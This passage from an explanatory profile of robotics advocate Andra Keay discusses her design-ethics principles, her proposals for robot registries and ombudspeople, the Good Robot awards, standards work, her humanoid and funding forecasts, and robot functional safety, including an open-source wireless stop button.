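Keay told O'Reilly that she had followed the groups working on the ethics, law and standards of robotics and found them valuable, but "often acting after the fact". Designers, by contrast, work before there is a product to regulate. She compared robots with cars, which reshaped cities, jobs, culture, law and infrastructure over about thirty years. She thought robotics was at the start of a similar period, when it is easiest to influence what happens. In *Making good robots*, a keynote from that year or soon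 after, Keay (2017) told an audience of data specialists that builders should consider all the social consequences of releasing their technology.

She also borrowed a principle from the industrial designer Dieter Rams, who wanted as little design as possible. For a robot, this means no unnecessary features or interaction. This could prevent harm. For example, a robot without a microphone can't record conversations, even if its owner wants it to.

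The argument works best for features that are hard to change after the robot leaves the factory, such as its body and sensors. It works less well when the harm depends on how somebody uses the robot. For example, two delivery robots may have the same camera, but one operator may delete the footage while the other sells it. The comparison with cars also points towards regulation. Cars carry number plates because governments required them, not because designers thought of them early.

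Keay would probably agree with much of this. She told Simpleweb that she wanted to help governments develop requirements for accountability. Her second law depends on legislators having done their job, but she wants designers to start work before the legislators have finished.

### Augmented stupidity

In the same interview, Keay predicted "stupid short term problems" and dismissed the idea that AI would take over the world or that robots would hurt people. She uses the term "augmented stupidity" because machines built to augment human ability also augment human stupidity. In automated trading, for example, a mistake that might have cost one trader a modest sum repeats at high speed and costs billions. Machines amplify human bias in the same way, as when users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce hate speech.

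Her fullest example is a system for deciding who is eligible for health benefits. The people who commission such a system may want both the best benefits and the lowest costs, which conflict. In the case she described, the software skipped some steps, and people didn't get care they were legally entitled to. The developers blamed the designers, the designers blamed whoever had commissioned the system, and the commissioners blamed the way it was introduced. Everybody could also assume that the applicant probably wasn't eligible, and the only check left was for a sick person to complain.

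Keay didn't name the programme, so the details are hard to verify. Stupidity also may not have been the problem. If the buyer mainly wanted to save money, a system that wrongly refused people was doing part of what the buyer wanted, so some people would see the error as a policy while others would see it as a bug.

She proposes two remedies, auditing and "transparent modules". Auditing means checking decisions without waiting for a complaint. Companies build robots and AI systems largely from parts they did not make, such as vision libraries, navigation packages and sensors, and trust them to work as expected. If these parts were transparent modules, open to inspection, it would be easier to find where a decision went wrong.

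Auditing looks more useful than transparency. An auditor could compare a sample of refusals with the eligibility rules and find the wrongful ones, whether they came from a bug or from a wish to save money. Transparent parts only help if somebody looks at them, and the system can skip a step between parts even when each one works correctly. Robotics is already a partial test of this, because Keay estimates that nearly all robotics start-ups build on ROS, whose code anyone can read. She still found that nobody was putting enough effort into auditing.

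### Who would enforce the rules?

A company loses nothing by ignoring the five laws, and Keay has explained why many will. She told Simpleweb that founders, on the whole, "are not really engaged with" building things that are auditable and accountable, and that public companies answer to shareholders who look at quarterly returns. Pew Research Center's *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm* (2021) found similar doubts about AI in general in a survey of 602 respondents, though Pew invited them to take part and they weren't a random sample.

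Keay accepts the objection and applies it to everyone else's principles too. In her Arm essay she wrote that ethical principles don't matter "if they don't include calls to action and accountability metrics". She cited the accountancy firm PwC's review of 59 documents on AI ethics. More than three-quarters mentioned accountability, but only for the AI, not for the principles themselves. In 2023 she called most such documents "ethical hand wringing".

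So in 2020 she attached five practical proposals to her laws:

- a registry of robots, with licence plates and a database of owners and operators;
- transparency about algorithms, through benchmark tests and "model cards", short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it performs;
- independent ethical review boards, as in biotechnology;
- ombudspeople to act between the public, policymakers and the industry;
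- awards and case studies for good robots.

Keay had raised some of this before. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on AI standards, and she signed Silicon Valley Robotics' *Response to NIST RFI 2019-08818*. It lists 17 concerns, including the lack of any process for testing, auditing and registering robots, or for members of the public to contest what a robot does. The ombudsperson is meant to fill that last gap. She imagines a global network that would hear complaints, collect evidence of misuse and hold people to account under local regulations.

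These proposals improve on a list of principles because each would give somebody a job to do. But most of them need enforcement, which the five laws lack. A voluntary registry would mainly attract careful operators, the ones people least need to trace. An ombudsperson without legal powers can publicise a complaint but can't make a company answer it. Review boards have influence in medical research because researchers often can't proceed without their approval. Keay seems to have understood this, since in November 2020 SVR was preparing the proposals for the incoming White House administration. No sign of a response has turned up.

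Praise was the part that SVR could do alone. According to its *Good Robot Design Council & Guidelines*, SVR invited design experts in 2016 to form a council that would launch formally in early 2017. On the same page, SVR promises news in 2019 of how to join, so the council can't have been very active in between.

Robohub's *Celebrating the good robots!* (2020) announced SVR's first "Good Robot" awards, which went to 52 companies, products and individuals that December. Keay favors awards because they can start a discussion about good robots at once, while new standards and certificates take years. Winners included FarmWise's weeding robot, which spares crops from pesticides, and Catalia Health's Mabu, which helps patients keep to their treatment. Among the individual "champions" were Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, known for testing commercial face-analysis software for bias, the kind of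 audit Keay had asked for.

The awards are a weak way to enforce ethics, though. The only numerical threshold in the announcement is $1 million in revenue, for the commercialisation prize. Keay has said that the judging also considers responsible design, but the announcement doesn't explain how the judges measured it, so the awards fall short of the test she set for other people's principles. SVR was also judging organisations it had ties to. One of the two prizes for overall excellence went to Fetch Robotics, whose founder, Melonee Wise, has been SVR's president. Willow Garage and SRI, both founding members, won prizes too, as did Cruise, a sponsor, and Robohub, which Keay says she co-founded. Many of them may have deserved to win, and Willow Garage's influence is hard to dispute, but an outsider can't tell from the list which robots are good and which merely have ties to SVR.

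### Standards committees

Technical standards have more force than awards because customers can write them into contracts and governments can write them into law. Keay has taken part in three standards efforts, each time as one of many participants.

The first was the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, which IEEE launched in April 2016. Its members wrote *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long set of recommendations, and proposed standards projects on subjects such as transparency, algorithmic bias and fail-safe design. One project overlaps with Keay's rule on feigned emotion because it covers "nudging", in which a robot steers a user's behaviour or emotions. Her CV lists her as a member from 2017 to June 2019. The initiative had more than 250 members by the document's second edition, and nothing shows which passages, if any, she wrote.

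By her own account, she joined a committee and working group of OCEANIS, the Open Community for Ethics in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, in 2019. BSI, the British standards body and a founding member, describes OCEANIS in *Addressing ethics in autonomous and intelligent systems* as a community of organisations that want to use standards to deal with ethical problems. OCEANIS is a discussion forum, so her membership doesn't mean that she drafted a standard. A copy of the OCEANIS home page shows SVR's logo among the participants, which suggests that she represented the association.

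The third effort did produce a standard. IEEE's P3400 working group, chaired by Robby Robson, began in 2022 to write rules for inclusive language in technical documents, and Keay's CV lists her as a member from that June. Knodel (2025), in *IEEE Std 3400-2025*, traces the work to a wider campaign, after the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, against engineering terms such as "master/slave" and "whitelist/blacklist". The subject was close to that of Keay's thesis, which was about robots with the names of slaves. IEEE approved the standard on 19 June 2025 and published it on 1 August, with requirements for finding and replacing such terms (IEEE, 2025).

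## What does she do now, and what does she say about humanoid robots?

Keay still runs Silicon Valley Robotics (SVR). On *Speaker*, the page where she offers talks to conferences, she also calls herself the robotics fellow at Singularity University. Singularity is a company that teaches executives about new technology, not an accredited university.

Her job at the Association for Manufacturing Technology has probably ended. Her CV lists it as current, but a copy of her LinkedIn profile gives an end date of March 2024. The profile is more likely to be right, because someone had to enter that date and the CV may simply not have been updated. Her visiting post at Berkeley has probably ended too, since her speaker page lists neither position.

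Keay works with the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, but it is less clear whether she holds an office in it. SVR and IEEE jointly scheduled an investment summit and a manufacturing workshop for April 2026, and she co-wrote *Insights from the 2025 Global Robotics Industry Funding Report* (Shehadi, Keay and colleagues, 2026), an article on investment for the society's magazine. This work is consistent with holding an office, but neither the magazine's announcement of the article nor her speaker page mentions one.

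Keay now publishes mainly in Robots & Startups, her Substack newsletter. Post titles in its *Sitemap* (2026) range from "Who won the Robot World Cup?" to "Why a SPAC for Agility makes sense", about a robot maker going public by merging with a shell company. Paying subscribers get her monthly count of robotics investments. She also uses the newsletter to publicise SVR's member companies and to invite investors into a database of start-ups seeking funding, so she promotes the market she reports on.

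### How many humanoids?

Humanoids have attracted many of the investors who used to avoid robots. More than 2,000 people attended the Humanoids Summit in Mountain View in December 2025. Its founder, the investor Modar Alaoui, said that Silicon Valley's investors had long found robots difficult and "boring, honestly" (Fortune, 2025).

Some forecasters imagine ten billion humanoids by 2040, more than one for every person alive. Keay's answer, at her San Francisco talk in spring 2026, was "no way". Foley & Lardner's account of the talk then gives a realistic ceiling of about 500,000 by 2035, but this figure may not be hers. The two hosts who wrote the account, a lawyer and an investor in robotics companies, quote only "no way" from her and misspell her first name through much of the piece. She doesn't seem to have published the figure herself.

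The reasoning is easier to trust than the figure of ten billion humanoids by 2040. According to the same account, the world has two to three million industrial robots after sixty years. Unitree, the Chinese company that makes the most humanoids, shipped about 5,500 robots in 2025, and that count may include some with four legs. To reach ten billion by 2040, manufacturers would have to make about 700 million a year on average.

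Morgan Stanley is more optimistic, and Keay reported its forecast in Robots & Startups' *Learnings from 2025 in robots and startups*. The bank expected 28,000 humanoids to be sold in China in 2026, twice its earlier estimate, and thought annual sales there could reach 54 million by 2050. Steady growth between those figures would be about 37% a year and would put Chinese sales at roughly 480,000 in 2035. If the ceiling of 500,000 means one year's sales, the optimists and the sceptics nearly agree about 2035. If it means every humanoid in existence, as the comparison with industrial robots suggests, China alone would pass it in 2032 and the ceiling looks low, though the bank may not expect such smooth growth.

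Keay writes more about whether humanoids are ready than about how many there will be. She discussed this in Robots & Startups' *1X, K-Scale, Gradient etc. Are humanoids ready for roll out?*, after 1X opened pre-orders for its home robot NEO and K-Scale, a start-up with a cheap open-source humanoid, closed and refunded its customers. She asked whether a premature launch would hurt the whole industry or help it by attracting interest and money. Citing the roboticist Rodney Brooks, she noted that inflated expectations generally lead to a let-down. She left open whether humanoids need hands, which markets are ready for them, and whether the human shape is the best one. She praised K-Scale's founder for closing while he could still pay his staff and early customers.

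Keay advises treating every humanoid deployment in the next five years as what her hosts call "discovery, not validation". Their example is a pilot at BMW with robots from Figure AI, a Californian company. The robots were available only half the time, but the pilot still helped show what such robots might do in a factory. This is sensible advice for a buyer, though it could also excuse any result. Keay tells founders to decide in advance what they are trying to prove and what would force them to change course, which would help prevent that.

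### Touch, and the house as a robot

The chief scientist of Addverb, a robot maker, raised the issue of touch from her audience, pointing out that nobody can light a match with anaesthetised fingers, however much they have read about matches. Developers train much of the AI in humanoids on words and images from the internet, which contain no record of pressure, force or grip. Keay agreed, and joked about "hand as a service". She is more excited by new companies that make touch sensors and grippers than by any humanoid company.

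Robots can already handle some household objects. An issue of Robots & Startups reported that LG's robot CLOiD folded towels and took milk out of a refrigerator at the CES trade fair in January 2026. Handling a match, though, requires a more precise grip than folding a towel. The same issue listed three new touch-sensing designs that other builders can copy from a public library of robot hardware. The lack of touch sensing therefore looks more like a reason for delay than proof that humanoids can't do fine work.

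Keay doesn't expect the first household robot to be a humanoid. She told her hosts that it won't be Rosie, the robot maid in the cartoon *The Jetsons*, and is more likely to be the house itself. She expects most robotics to be invisible by 2035, in furniture, vehicles, hospitals and fields, and says the average car is already a robot.

Whether this prediction has come true depends on what counts as a robot. If a car does, then a house with automatic doors and heating probably does too, and the prediction has partly come true. If a robot has to move around and do chores, then many families' first robot was a vacuum cleaner. The predicted invisibility conflicts with Keay's own rule that people should be able to identify a robot and whoever is responsible for it. A delivery robot can carry a licence plate, but it is hard to see where to put one on a voice-controlled kitchen.

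### A bubble in capital

When her hosts asked whether robotics had reached a turning point or a bubble, Keay said the bubble was in capital, not robotics. She argued that a robot is hard to replace because it becomes part of how a warehouse or hospital runs, whereas customers can easily drop software. On this view, investors may be paying too much for companies that make useful machines.

The distinction is less clear than it sounds, because investors' money buys shares in robotics companies. If those shares are overpriced, robotics is in a bubble in the ordinary financial sense. But Keay could still be right that the robots would keep working after prices fell, much as people kept using the web after the dot-com crash.

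In *Robotics Funding Rounds by Month*, Keay (2026) adds up the investment rounds she can find worldwide each month, which gives some idea of how robotics investment is changing.

| Month in 2026 | Rounds | Total | Largest round for which she gives an amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 110 | $4.30 billion | Waabi, self-driving vehicles, $750 million |
| February | 113 | $4.39 billion, without Waymo | Waymo, robotaxis, $16 billion |
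| March | 134 | $6.13 billion | Shield AI, military drones, $2 billion |
| April | 109 | $3.19 billion | none given |
| May | 107 | $7.16 billion | Anduril, weapons and drones, $5 billion |
| June | 136 | $6.57 billion | none given |

The six months add up to about $31.8 billion without Waymo, nearly as much as the $33 billion she first gave for the whole of 2025. The number of rounds per month rose by about a quarter over the 2025 average, while the money per month nearly doubled, so most of the growth came from larger rounds. This pattern would roughly fit a capital bubble, but it would also fit an industry whose companies are maturing and need factories. In early September, Keay said investment so far that year was four times that of 2025, presumably meaning the same months.

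A few companies account for much of the growth. Anduril raised 70% of May's total. Keay wrote that May would equal April even without Anduril, but by her figures the remainder is $2.16 billion, about a third less than April. Waymo's round was nearly four times as large as all other February funding combined. Monthly totals can swing widely even in a quiet stretch. They fell from $5.58 billion in September 2025, by Keay's count, to $2.19 billion in October.

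Including weapons companies makes the claim harder to support. In her June count, Keay asked whether defence was booming or in a bubble, and cited Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, who thinks defence technology valuations are becoming unrealistic. Investors value Anduril at $61 billion. If investment in Anduril counts as robotics investment, a bubble in defence is at least partly a bubble in robotics.

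Humanoids receive a smaller share of robotics investment than their publicity suggests. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* gives roughly $3 billion for 2025, up from $1.4 billion in 2024, while Foley & Lardner give $3.7 billion for 2025. Either figure is about a tenth of Keay's total for the year. In April 2026, she found that humanoid money was still going to Chinese companies, while investors elsewhere funded medical, construction, logistics and many other robots. A collapse in humanoids would hurt the industry, but most robotics companies don't depend on them.

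State of AI had predicted that investment in humanoids would fade because the companies would struggle to find customers. Investment grew instead, and State of AI now attributes its mistake to assuming that a lack of customers would limit funding. This is good evidence for Keay's view that capital has outpaced the market. The difference between two companies' valuations also supports her view. Investors value Figure at $39 billion, while Serve Robotics agreed in January 2026 to buy Diligent Robotics, whose robots carry laboratory samples around hospitals, in a deal that valued Diligent's common stock at $29 million. Keay's hosts list moving blood samples among the high-value jobs that robot companies should pursue.

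All these totals are approximate. Keay wrote in January 2026 that she had meant to do more fact-checking before publishing her 2025 total, but changed her mind when she saw other people publishing bigger ones. Those totals are weak support for hers, since they may have included more kinds of company. A month later, she estimated the 2025 total at about $35 billion. In most months, she has no amount for about a third of the funding rounds, though she thinks most of the missing amounts are small.

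She also interprets investment differently in different places. In the summary of the article by Shehadi and colleagues, rising investment is a sign that the industry is maturing, whereas in her talk the surplus of capital was the problem. Both could be true of different companies. But her argument that robots are hard to replace applies only to robots that customers have already built into their work, and she advises that humanoid deployments will remain experiments for another five years.

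### Will robots create jobs?

Keay is optimistic about how automation will affect work. The takeaways from Singularity's *Andra Keay on the New Rules for Life with Autonomous Machines*, a podcast with Gary Bolles, include that automation can create jobs instead of destroying them and that work will become more "human-centric". In San Francisco, she said that judgement, taste, presence and relationships will be worth more as machines spread. People still pay more for food cooked by a person, even though robot chefs were expected to wipe out restaurant work.

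Her case is strongest for jobs nobody wants. A robot that fills a post left vacant for a year takes no one's job, and it may keep open a business that employs other people. Keay's hosts recommend that robot companies pursue such jobs, along with work where labour is scarce, expensive or heavily regulated.

But labour can be expensive without being scarce. Where a hospital already pays a qualified person to carry medicines, a robot saves money mainly by replacing that person. New jobs may appear elsewhere, for instance in robot maintenance, but the courier may not have the training for them or live near them. A rise in total employment would therefore not necessarily help the people who lost their jobs. The restaurant example has a similar weakness, because if human cooking becomes a luxury, fewer people will buy it and restaurants will need fewer cooks. Keay may still be right about total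 employment, but the example of chefs is weak evidence for her claim.

### What do the safety rules miss?

Keay's current talks include "The Real Laws of Robotics", in which she argues that product liability, users' expectations, investors' timetables and infrastructure govern real robots, rather than Asimov's laws. This list is more commercial than her own five laws. In the title of a post on 3 October 2026, she suggested that cybersecurity may be "a missing piece for functional safety" but called enforcement "the real deal".

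Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its controls working correctly, such as a robot arm stopping when a sensor detects a person. Engineers traditionally ask how likely the sensor or the circuit is to fail, but a hacker can switch off the safety function while every part still works. Home robots also put privacy at risk. In the discussion of NEO that Keay published in November 2025, the roboticist Serena Ivaldi warned that when a remote worker steers a robot over the internet, the robot sends out pictures and sound from inside the home, which hackers could access.

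Standards writers have begun to close this gap for factory robots. Robotics and Automation News reported that the 2025 revision of R15.06, the US safety standard for industrial robots, includes guidance on cybersecurity as part of safety planning. Humanoids have a more basic problem. According to *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026), no published safety standard for a specific type of machine covers industrial mobile robots that must balance to stay upright. Cutting the power makes most machines safer, but it can make a two-legged robot fall on someone.

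Keay is right to emphasize enforcement, because the US standard is voluntary. The Robot Report says that large customers often demand compliance before they buy, and that the workplace safety regulator, OSHA, may use the standard as a benchmark, with heavy penalties possible after an accident. A family buying a humanoid lacks a large customer's leverage, and OSHA's job is to protect workers. The European Union has gone further. *Regulatory and compliance*, a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke, counts at least five overlapping sets of rules for consumer robots. Manufacturers' reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act started in September 2026, wider product liability applies from December, and a new machinery regulation follows in January 2027.

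Keay's most specific proposals on enforcement are still the robot registry and the ombudspeople she suggested in 2020. In September 2026 she also promoted a technical remedy, an open-source project that "might just save your life. Or a few fingers." This is very probably the wireless stop button from the *Open Source Safety Consortium*. Two days after promoting the project, she published an interview on robot safety with Ilia Baranov, a co-founder of Polymath Robotics, which is a founding member of the consortium.

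The button sends the robot a message ten times a second over an encrypted connection, according to OSHWA's *Protective Stop* (2026). Two independent channels read the switch. If the message is "stop", or if messages stop arriving, software on the robot's side brings the robot to a controlled halt. A flat battery or a jammed signal therefore stops the robot too. Encryption makes it harder for an attacker to forge the message that keeps the robot running, but it wouldn't help if the attacker had already taken over the software that receives the messages.

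The consortium is publishing its hazard analyses, tests and known gaps with the design, so that other companies don't have to start from nothing. It warns that the button has no safety certificate yet and that each machine still needs its own analysis. The Open Source Hardware Association (OSHWA) has certified only that the design is open. Free safety evidence should help small companies that want to build safe robots but can't afford the engineering. It gives careless companies no new reason to make their robots safe, and Keay considers this lack of motivation the most important part of the problem.
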